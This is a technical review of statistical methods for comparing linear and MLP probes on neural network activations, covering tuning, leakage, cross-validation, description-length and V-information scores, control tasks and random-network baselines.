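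In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used 100 seeds for each type of probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each type, they kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, which lowered test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the seed of median validation loss. The choice of probe type mattered more. At the median seed, the best type had a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the linear probe.

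To compare two types of probe, they resampled the seeds, took the best seed of each type by validation loss, and counted how often one type had the lower test loss. Their selected probe beat the linear probe in every resample but another leading design in only 51%. These frequencies don't account for variation between test sets, only between seeds. The gap between the selected and linear probes also reflects more than nonlinearity, because the linear probe averaged its scores over all tokens and missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, whereas the selected probe scored short windows of tokens.

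More seeds cannot make up for a single round of tuning. If k runs share the same settings, their scores are correlated, and the variance of their average is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

where V is the variance of one run and ρ the correlation between runs. With ρ = 0.5 the variance never falls below V/2, however many runs there are. Bouthillier and colleagues found that up to 100 runs with new initial weights were worth, at best, about two runs in which everything changed, including the tuning. Changing the data and all other sources except the tuning was much better, and in some tasks nearly matched the full procedure at 1/51 of the computing cost.

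"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends reporting the share of paired runs in which one method beats the other. The researcher accepts a difference if the whole confidence interval for that share is above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. In simulations with 50 runs, this rule found a false difference about 5% of the time and missed a real one about 30% of the time. Comparing one run of each method gave error rates of about 10% and 75%.

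### Equal tuning

The gain from a nonlinear probe is the difference in performance between it and a linear probe, so tuning either one poorly distorts the result. In *RAPTOR*, a learned kernel beat a linear probe with a fixed penalty but not one with a tuned penalty.

An equal tuning budget usually gives each estimator the same number of configurations. This favours the estimator with fewer settings, as it did in the study of 113 datasets. Ten random draws from an MLP's many combinations have a 40% chance of including one of the best 5%, and it takes 59 draws to raise that chance to 95%. It is better to plot each probe's best validation score against the number of configurations tried, and to continue until both curves are flat. If the best penalty is at the edge of its range, the range is too narrow.

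### Choosing the best score on the test set

The highest of many test scores probably benefited from luck. Suppose ten MLP configurations are all as accurate as the linear probe, at 80%, and the test set has 1,000 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten is on average 1.9 points above the true accuracy, and the best of 100 is 3.2 points above it. Probes trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, but even if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten is still 1.4 points too high on average, and a researcher who relied on that score would report a nonlinear gain that does not exist.

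*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how much leakage inflates test scores on 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Choosing the configuration by its test score raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten seeds raised it by 0.045. Rescaling the features with statistics from the whole dataset, which textbooks warn against, changed AUC by at most 0.005. The gain from picking seeds disappeared by 5,000 rows. These datasets had a median of 18 features, far fewer than most probes use, so the figures for probes may differ. Picking the best seed is especially misleading when comparing probes because it raises the MLP's score but not that of a penalised logistic regression.

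Choosing the layer by test accuracy can inflate a probe's score. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes at 12 layers of each model and chose the layer using separate data. Reporting the layer with the highest test accuracy would have raised the scores by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *RAPTOR* chose the layer separately for each method and data split, using only validation data.

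Testing many layers also produces false positives. With 32 layers and no real gain anywhere, a 5% threshold gives 1.6 significant results on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which raises the critical value of McNemar's statistic from 3.84 to about 10. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that, without such a correction, found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper reproduced the error in a BERT network with random weights. Without a correction, some of the network's activations correlated significantly with the sentiment of film reviews.

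### Nested cross-validation

With a few hundred examples, separate validation and test sets are too small to be useful. Cross-validation splits the data into folds and tests on each in turn, but if the same folds are also used to choose the settings, the scores are too high. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), earlier experiments found that this inflation grows with the number of settings searched and is worst at sample sizes in the low hundreds. The inflation therefore tends to favour an MLP over a linear probe.

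Nested cross-validation uses two loops. The outer loop sets aside one fold for testing, and the inner loop splits the remaining data into its own folds to choose the probe's configuration. The researcher then refits the probe on all the remaining data and scores it once on the outer fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds and ten configurations, the search takes 250 fits for each estimator at each layer. The scores have less bias but more variance.

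*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this method for a linear probe with 8,192 input features and only 100 examples. It then repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. To get the p-value, it added one to the number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels, then divided by 201. This tests whether a probe beats chance but doesn't compare it with another probe.

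Confidence intervals from cross-validation are often too narrow, because the folds share most of their training data. The common method divides the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds. Roth found that 95% intervals of this kind contained the true score only 55% of the time.

### Keeping related examples together

A probe may recognise a test example if its training set contains a closely related one, such as another excerpt from the same song or another answer to the same question.

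*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a severe case of leakage between training and test data. Its probe predicted which of two replies people preferred from the difference between the replies' activations. The dataset also included a copy of each pair with the sign of the difference reversed and the opposite label. Accuracy was 84.5% when rows were split at random, but only 56% to 62% when both copies of a pair were kept in the same split.

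Putting near-copies in both the training and test sets can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. After a random split, the probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, because it gave test examples the labels of their near-copies in training. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set gave 0.56.

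Such leaks can make nonlinear probes look better than linear ones. When Roth copied 10% of the rows across the split, logistic regression benefited less than nearest neighbours and three tree-based methods. Not every dataset has the problem; in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 on five models.

### How much data a comparison needs

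Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to estimate how much data is needed to compare two probes. The researcher fits both probes on a small pilot sample and records their accuracies, R₁ and R₂. A generalisation bound limits how far a fitted probe's accuracy is likely to be from the best that its family can reach. Zhu and colleagues set this bound to half the observed difference, |R₁ − R₂|/2, because the ranking of the probes cannot reverse if each is closer than that to its best accuracy. They then solve for n, the number of training examples.

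For accuracy, their bound is

√(2 ln(2F/δ) / n)

where F is the number of different probes in the family and δ = 10⁻⁸ is the probability that the bound fails. They count the linear probes by assuming that each weight is a 32-bit number with 2³² possible values. For d + 1 weights they write F = 2³² × (d + 1), but the possibilities multiply, so the correct count is 2 to the power 32(d + 1). With d = 4,096, the difference is enormous:

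| Count of linear probes | ln F | Bound at n = 65,536 | n for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2³² × 4,097, as published | 30.5 | 0.039 | 40,000 |
| 2 to the power 32 × 4,097 | 90,874 | 1.67 | 73 million |

Two accuracies can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.67 is uninformative. The published count also barely raises the data requirement for more flexible probes. An MLP with 20 hidden units on 768 activations has 20 times as many parameters as a linear probe, but the formula requires only 6% more data.

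The simulations do not depend on the bound. Zhu and colleagues probed BERT and other text encoders on SentEval, a collection of language tasks, with four training examples for each test example. To estimate power, they repeatedly drew part of the test set, applied McNemar's test and calculated the share of significant results. The paper prints the test's formula with proportions instead of counts, which omits a factor of n and would give a statistic of 0.004 for the 60-against-40 example. The simulated power rises with test set size, so the calculations probably used counts.

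| Comparison | Task | Test items for a power of 0.8 | Matching training size | Training size from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, intact or damaged | Detect swapped words | 256 | 1,024 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT or GloVe | Detect tense | 4,096 | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4.6 million |
| Linear probe or MLP | Classify sentence length | 3,072 | 12,288 | 40,001 to 148,437 |
| Linear probe or MLP | Detect swapped words | More than 16,384 | More than 65,536 | 801,472 to 7.8 million |

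The damaged BERT had extra training on scrambled text, and GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. In the first three comparisons, the bound required at least three times as much data as the simulations did, and the amount it required varied widely with the size of the pilot. In the fourth, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the two probes did not differ detectably, so the bound's recommendations were meaningless.

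The pilot study remains useful without the bound. The researcher can use it to estimate how often each probe alone is right, put those rates into the power formula for McNemar's test, and collect a test set of the resulting size. A pilot of 200 items with a 12-to-8 split estimates the rates poorly, so the researcher should repeat the calculation as more data arrive. The final test should use new items, because stopping as soon as the statistic passes 3.84 would produce false positives more than 5% of the time.

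## Scores that charge for data and complexity

A significance test compares two probes at one sample size. If an MLP probe wins with 10,000 training examples, the test doesn't show whether it would also win with 500. Several scores are designed to account for this by penalizing data use or complexity.

These scores replace accuracy with log loss, −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the true label. For a yes-or-no label, the loss is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction, 0.01 bits for a confident correct one (p = 0.99), and 6.6 bits for a confident mistake (p = 0.01).

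### Sending labels in blocks

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed scoring probes by minimum description length (MDL). Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

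The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message. In the online code, both people train it on the labels already sent, using the same settings and random seed. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train a probe on those labels, use it to code the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

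t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability under the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code length approximates the area under the learning curve, with log loss on the vertical axis.

Suppose there are 1,600 yes-or-no labels, probe A is linear and probe B is an MLP:

| Labels | Bits per label, A | Total bits, A | Bits per label, B | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
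| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.4 | 160 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.2 | 160 |
| All | | 560 | | 650 |

The MLP predicts better by the last block, but its code is 90 bits longer because it did worse on the earlier ones. If both probes kept their final rates, the MLP's code would become the shorter one after another 1,800 labels.

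Voita and Titov did not test a linear probe. They compared MLPs with one and two hidden layers at predicting parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model, with about 950,000 labelled words. The results for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings were:

| Hidden units per layer | Accuracy, one hidden layer | Code length, one hidden layer (kilobits) | Accuracy, two hidden layers | Code length, two hidden layers (kilobits) |
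|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.6% | 90 | 97.6% | 93 |
| 250 | 97.5% | 87 | 97.7% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 88 | 97.5% | 96 |

Across three ELMo layers and five probe widths, adding a second hidden layer to the probe lengthened the code in all 15 comparisons, by 1 to 9%, while accuracy on the real labels hardly changed. On the word embeddings, a probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags, one assigned to each distinct word, than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the arbitrary tags needed a longer code (302 kilobits against 173).

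Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution over the weights, and the code length for the weights is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the fitted distribution and that prior. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions take few bits to send. The variational and online codes ranked the layers similarly, but Voita and Titov noted that a 2018 study of image classifiers had found variational codes far longer than online ones.

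### Block sizes and switching between probes

The code length depends on where the blocks end. If the blocks in the example ended at 100, 400 and 1,600, the probes trained on 100 labels would code the next 300, and those trained on 400 would code the next 1,200. The linear probe's code would grow to 640 bits and the MLP's to 850, widening the gap from 90 bits to 210 with no change in either probe.

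Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of their data, or about 950 words. In a study with 1,000 examples, the same percentage is a single label. A probe trained on so little data may make confident mistakes that each add many bits to the codelength, so a small study needs a larger first block or a way to make the probe's probabilities less extreme.

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, describe coding in blocks as an approximation to retraining after every label. They instead updated image classifiers continually on new and old examples, which usually gave shorter codes for the same amount of computation. They also showed that MDL can detect the effect of irrelevant inputs. Each of their images combined three handwritten digits, one per colour channel, and the label was the red digit. After training on 100,000 images, networks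 given one, two or three channels were about equally accurate. The codes were about 300 nats (430 bits) longer for the networks given irrelevant channels, and most of that excess came from the first 2,000 images.

Another weakness is that one probe has to code the whole dataset, although the best probe may change as data accumulate. In the example, the sender could add one bit to each of the last four blocks to indicate which probe to use. Using the linear probe for the first three of these blocks and the MLP for the last would take 524 bits, less than either probe alone.

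Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) automated this in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*. Their score combines the predictions of a linear probe and MLPs with one to seven hidden layers, weighting each by how well it has predicted so far and allowing the best probe to change as more data arrives. They applied it to 14 frozen vision networks and 19 image datasets. The linear probe was the top choice in only about 5% of the 266 combinations, all involving natural images. One hidden layer was usually enough for natural images, but probes with three or more often scored best on tasks such as counting objects or estimating distances.

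The choice of probe also changed how the networks ranked. A ResNet-50 trained with labels came third of six by linear accuracy, fifth by the best MLP accuracy and last by the switching score. These changes are weak evidence, because the average ranks of the networks involved differed by less than the paper's significance threshold.

### Information relative to a family of probes

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined V-information, the information that a stated family V of predictors can use. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach without the activations, and H_V(Y | h) the lowest it can reach with them. Then

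I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

On the four XOR points, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. The best linear predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to each label at every point, so the activations contain 0 bits of usable information for the linear family, compared with 1 bit for MLPs with two hidden ReLU units.

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every function, and is proportional to R² when V contains linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase as a network processes its input. For example, the next layer of BlueDot's puzzle network made the property "mentions a country" available to linear probes.

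V-information does not penalize a family of probes for needing more data, because its definition uses the best predictor in the family V, however many examples it takes to find. If the losses in the last block were each family's best, the MLP family would score higher, with 0.80 bits to the linear family's 0.75. When one family contains another and the two predict equally well without the activations, the larger family never has less V-information, so any penalty for complexity comes from the choice of V.

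Xu and colleagues proved bounds on how far an estimate of V-information from n examples can be from the true value. For a linear family with limited weights, activations of length at most 1 and a numerical label between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.32 nats at n = 10,000, with 90% confidence. The largest possible V-information in that setting is 0.5 nats, so the bound is too loose to settle most probe comparisons.

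They did not compare linear and MLP probes on a network's activations. In their most relevant experiment, they trained features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. Other families could usually extract more of the attribute than the family used in training could.

*Conditional probing* (2021) extends V-information to measure what activations add to a baseline, such as the original word vectors. One probe receives the baseline and the activations, another receives the baseline and zeros, and the score is how much lower the first probe's log loss is. Suppose a label consists of two independent bits, and the baseline holds one while the activations hold the other. Probing each separately and subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score gives 0, but the conditional score gives the 1 bit that the activations add.

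The baseline also needs a suitable probe. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, an MLP beat a linear probe on CLIP's early layers but did worse than logistic regression, which scored 0.359, on the list of the caption's words. Using the MLP for both inputs therefore weakens the baseline and makes the activations look better by comparison.

### The cost of reaching a target loss

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, pointed out that code length can rank representations differently as the dataset grows. If the labels are noisy, it also grows without limit. They proposed choosing a target loss ε and measuring the cost of reaching it. With L(n) as the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples, surplus description length is

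Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over all n

The related ε sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) is at most ε. Treating each loss in the example as constant within its block gives:

| Target loss (bits per label) | Surplus, linear | Surplus, MLP | Labels needed, linear | Labels needed, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 120 bits | 250 bits | 400 | 800 |
| 0.2 | More than 240 bits | 330 bits | More than 800 | 800 |

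The linear probe has the smaller surplus if a loss of 0.3 is good enough, but only the MLP is known to reach 0.2. If the linear probe levelled off at 0.25, its surplus for a target of 0.2 would be infinite. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the target loss ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs, but training that model takes more labels than many probing studies have.

Their experiments compared representations using only MLP probes with two hidden layers. With 60 examples of handwritten digits, an autoencoder's eight-number code had the shortest description length, at 94 nats, compared with 123 for features from a network trained on photographs. With 31,936 examples, the photograph features had the shorter description length, at 2,165 nats compared with 4,898 for the autoencoder's code. For a target of 0.1 nats, the surplus calculation returned only lower bounds at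 60 examples, which indicated that the data were insufficient. With the larger dataset, the photograph features reached the target after 3,395 examples, but the autoencoder's code did not reach it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract n times the final model's test loss from the online code length, so they don't need to choose a target. They developed the measure for fine-tuning language models, but the formula also works for probes. If the last block's losses equal the test losses, the linear probe's 560 bits split into 400 for what it still cannot predict and 160 for learning, and the MLP's 650 bits into 320 and 330. The number of bits for learning cannot rank probes by itself, since it would be zero for a probe that learned nothing.

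### Model evidence for a probe and a representation

The marginal likelihood, which can set the kernel of a Gaussian process, can also compare a linear probe with an MLP. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, call it the evidence and calculate it for each pair of representation R and probe specification P:

p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | f) p(f | R, P) df

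Here f stands for the probe's outputs on the whole dataset. The probe's architecture and weight decay determine the prior p(f | R, P). Each representation's score is its highest evidence over all the probes considered.

The evidence is the probability of all the labels, which is the product of the probability of each label given the earlier ones. So −log₂ of the evidence is the length of an online code that encodes one label at a time using Bayesian predictions. Poor predictions early in the sequence therefore lower a probe's evidence.

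Immer and colleagues compared linear probes with MLPs of one or two hidden layers, each with 100 units, on 28 language tasks. On tasks about words and the grammatical links between them, the evidence seldom favoured the linear probe, except for random representations. On two sentence tasks, BoolQ and RTE, it favoured the linear probe for every representation, but it was barely higher than for random vectors, so the probes had probably learned only to predict the most common answer. Evidence that favours a linear probe therefore does not always mean that the representation encodes the property linearly.

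The integral can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so they used a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained solution. Reordering the 100 hidden units, or flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights, gives the same function, so a probe with one hidden layer has 100! × 2¹⁰⁰ equivalent solutions. Counting only one of them can understate the log evidence by up to 433 nats. Because this error favours linear probes, the MLPs' success on the word tasks is somewhat more convincing.

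The prior is a larger concern. According to *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020), the evidence remains highly sensitive to the prior even when the data determine the fitted weights. For example, widening the prior tenfold on 100 well-determined weights hardly changes a probe's predictions but lowers the log evidence by about 230 nats. Immer and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the weight decay that maximised the evidence.

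*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) found that evidence can be negatively correlated with performance on new data. It proposes a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later labels, given the earlier ones. In the example with 1,600 labels, the linear and MLP probes tie at 320 bits when the first 400 labels are left out of the score, and the MLP scores better when the first 800 are left out. The conditional score is more relevant to performance on new data, but it penalizes slow learning less.

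### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MDL probes, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies an online code to Chronos, a forecasting network, and updates the probe on a mixture of new and old examples. V-information is now used outside probing too. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses it to put different comparisons on a common scale of bits. The paper also uses a version for single examples, which is negative when a model would predict better without the input.

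Most recent comparisons of linear and MLP probes still report accuracy, AUROC or R² at a single sample size. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), for example, uses a language model's activations to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The linear and MLP probes did about equally well under standard decoding, but for GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, the MLP's AUROC was 0.76 and the linear probe's was 0.64. The paper attributes the gap to a nonlinear encoding. Code lengths for both probes would also show how many labels the MLP needed to outperform the linear probe.

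## What a nonlinear gain says about the network

If an MLP probe reliably beats an equally well-tuned linear probe on the same activations, the network may have computed the property and stored it in a nonlinear form, as BlueDot's puzzle network did with countries. Or the network may have passed on only the information needed to compute the property, leaving the probe to compute it, as an MLP did with volatility on PatchTST's first layer. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how to tell these cases apart and whether the distinction makes sense.

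### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe predicts labels that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Its control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, in roughly the proportions of the real tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. No rule connects these tags to the words, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

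They trained probes on activations from the first layer of ELMo for about 40,000 sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout of 0.4 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the MLP's extra capacity might explain the small gain. Dropout did little to improve selectivity, but using fewer hidden units, the right weight decay or fewer training sentences raised it.

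The MLP also made errors that the linear probe mostly avoided. It often labelled "Systems" in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang hypothesized that the MLP picked up two separate cues, a plural ending and a proper name, and combined them itself.

Their other task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. An MLP with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. On random labels, the MLP scored 93.0% and the bilinear probe 82.4%. When Hewitt and Liang chose settings with selectivity in mind, the bilinear probe reached 91.0%, the MLP with one hidden layer 90.5%, and an MLP with two hidden layers 92.8%. They concluded that a bilinear function misses some of ELMo's information about syntax, but the evidence is a gain of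 1.8 points from the bilinear probe to the two-layer MLP.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the labels, not that it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but random labels only test for memorisation. A probe that computes volatility from raw numbers would also have high selectivity, because it has learned a general rule that works on the real labels but not on random ones.

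Accuracy on random tags also depends on the network. The same kind of linear probe scored 75.7% on an untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, because word identity is easier to read from some activations than from others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By that gap, it would have been the least selective probe in the paper, although a separate test had indicated the opposite.

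A control task is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it solve a task when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control gave every position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which left only the position effect. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

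### The mutual-information argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They defined the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations h and the label y:

I(y; h) = H(y) − H(y | h)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(y | h) is the uncertainty left once the activations h are known. A probe's expected log loss on new data equals H(y | h) plus a term D, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. D is never negative, so H(y) minus the log loss is at most the mutual information between the label and the activations. The strongest probe has the smallest D and so gives the best estimate of it. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the representation encoding it.

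The argument has a second step. Because the network computes h from the input x, the data-processing inequality gives

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

Processing an input can lose information about y but cannot add any. If every input produces different activations, the input can in principle be recovered from them, so the activations contain as much information about y as the input does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, this is also true of a randomly initialised network that keeps all inputs distinct.

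A weak probe's low score is not evidence that the representation lacks information. The amount of information also can't distinguish a well-trained network from a useless one if neither discards any. Some networks do discard information. Wav2Vec2, for example, removes loudness. For networks that don't, Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the representation.

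Hewitt and Liang asked how accessible the information is, and the theorem does not answer that. Text encrypted with a fixed key contains the same information as the original, but a probe would need far more examples, or a very unusual architecture, to read it.

Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT for parts of speech in 11 languages, training 50 deep MLPs for each estimate and keeping the one with the best validation loss. They also probed fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations identify the word, so they cannot hold less information about its part of speech than its fastText vector does. But the estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, with 37,769 training words, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attributed such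 reversals to finite training data.

V-information and description length are two attempts to define ease of extraction rigorously. In these terms, a nonlinear gain means that a property is more accessible to an MLP than to a linear probe at a given sample size. The gain alone doesn't show whether the network's training caused this difference.

### Random networks and raw inputs

To test whether a nonlinear gain reflects training, a researcher can run the linear and nonlinear estimators on two baselines. A randomly initialised copy of the network shows what the architecture alone provides, and the raw input shows what a probe can do without any network. If the gain is as large on these baselines as on the trained network, it is not evidence that the network learned a nonlinear code.

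Hewitt and Liang published the necessary scores, although they used them to compare layers. Their baseline was a random network on top of ELMo's word vectors, which mixes in information from neighbouring words without having learned how to:

| Activations | Part of speech, linear | Part of speech, MLP | Gain | Grammatical links, bilinear | Grammatical links, MLP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
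| Random network | 96.3% | 97.1% | 0.8 | 79.9% | 86.5% | 6.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 97.3% | 0.1 | 89.7% | 92.5% | 2.8 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 97.0% | 0.4 | 84.5% | 89.5% | 5.0 |

The gain was largest on the random network in both tasks, partly because the simpler probe made more errors there that could be corrected. For grammatical links, the MLP removed 33% of the simpler probe's errors on the random network, 27% on layer 1 and 32% on layer 2, so the relative gains were similar. Training mainly made syntax easier for both kinds of probe to read.

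The CLIP study *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* ran both estimators on CLIP's activations and on a raw-input baseline, the counts of the words in each caption. The activations came from the last token, which CLIP's text encoder uses to summarise the caption. The study built captions of up to five sentences, such as "A light is outside a shop", and changed one spatial relation in each. Each probe learned from about 1,200 original captions to name the relation, choosing among 16 options. Its score is how often it named the new relation in 242 edited captions, minus the chance rate of 1/16.

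| Probe's input | Logistic regression | MLP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.169 |
| CLIP, layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.066 |
| CLIP, layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 | 0.041 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.020 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 | −0.141 |

The MLP's gain at layer 2 probably came from recovering the words rather than from reading a nonlinear code for spatial relations, since the MLP scored about the same on word counts. With the better estimator for each input, layer 2 keeps about 60% of the available score.

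The gain at the last layer is well within the sampling error. The study concluded that the summary had lost the relation, even in nonlinear form. This is reasonable as a claim about what a probe can learn from 1,200 captions, although by the mutual-information argument the summary may still determine the relation in principle. The relation was still present elsewhere in the last layer, where a linear probe on the relation word's activations scored 0.933, close to the maximum of 0.938. When a linear probe fails at one token, trying other tokens can be more informative than trying a more flexible probe.

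### Linear probes need controls too

Linear probes can also succeed on wide random networks, as in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues. They explain this with a theorem, based on Rahimi and Recht's random features, about a random feature map f whose dot products f(x)·f(x') approach some kernel as its width grows. If the property is among the functions this kernel can build, then with high probability some weighted sum of a wide enough map's features predicts it with an error as small as desired.

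Because a ridge probe's predictions depend on the activations only through dot products, a linear ridge probe on any network's activations is exactly a kernel ridge regression on the raw inputs, with the kernel

k(x, x') = f(x)·f(x')

The inner products between activations of a wide, randomly initialized, untrained network define a general-purpose kernel. A linear probe on these activations is a kernel method in which the random network supplies the nonlinearity, so the probe can still learn the task itself.

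The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that a probe can find them from a given number of examples. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this with DINOv3, a vision network with d = 768, on generated scenes of people and animals. With a fixed penalty, linear probes predicted 12 position coordinates with an average R² of 0.88 from the trained network and 0.33 from a randomly initialised copy. Tuning the penalty raised the random network's R² to 0.66. The penalty therefore needs tuning for baselines as much as for the network of interest.

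Their reverse predictivity test can distinguish networks on which a linear probe performs equally well. Its R² is the share of the activations' variance that the known properties explain. In the simulation, the network trained with weight decay scored 0.99, a network trained without it scored 0.78, and the random network scored about 0.2. DINOv3 scored 0.18, compared with 0.02 for its random copy.

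A set of m properties can never explain more variance than the top m principal components, so these numbers should be compared with that ceiling. In one of the two visual styles, the ceiling was 0.61 for the trained network, and the properties explained about a third of that.

A network can encode a property well and still have a low reverse R². Suppose the activations are cos θ and sin θ, and the property is the angle θ, evenly spread between −180° and 180°. The angle determines the activations, but the reverse R² is 3/π², or about 0.30, because the code is curved. The measure also depends on how the variance is spread. On two standard collections of generated images, the trained network gave better forward predictions than its random copy but had a lower reverse R².

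### Whether the gain survives new data

An MLP probe can exploit more of the regularities that hold only in one dataset than a linear probe can. Testing both probes on data from a different source shows whether the nonlinear gain depends on those regularities.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the MLP's average AUROC gain of 0.037 was smaller than the drop from changing the data. Logistic regression probes trained on medical statements in textbook prose lost about 0.10 on average in the other three writing styles, 0.12 on a second collection of exam questions and 0.21 on a third.

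The simplest probe, difference of means, did best on the hardest style, the telegraphic shorthand of clinical notes. It beat logistic regression there on all four models, by 0.070 on average. The paper says the L2 penalty made logistic regression fit the textbook style too closely. A penalty that was too light is a more plausible explanation, because logistic regression with a very heavy penalty gives the difference-of-means direction. The penalty was fixed, and the probes had only about 800 training statements and more than 2,000 activations.

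Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from 6,049 essays in seven languages, drawn from nine collections. The probes used activations from seven embedding models, which are language models that turn a text into a vector. They tested the probes on a random 20% of the essays and on whole collections left out of training. They scored them by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average over all probes fell from 0.587 on the random split to 0.379 on new collections. A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length scored 0.446 on the random split and 0.336 on new collections.

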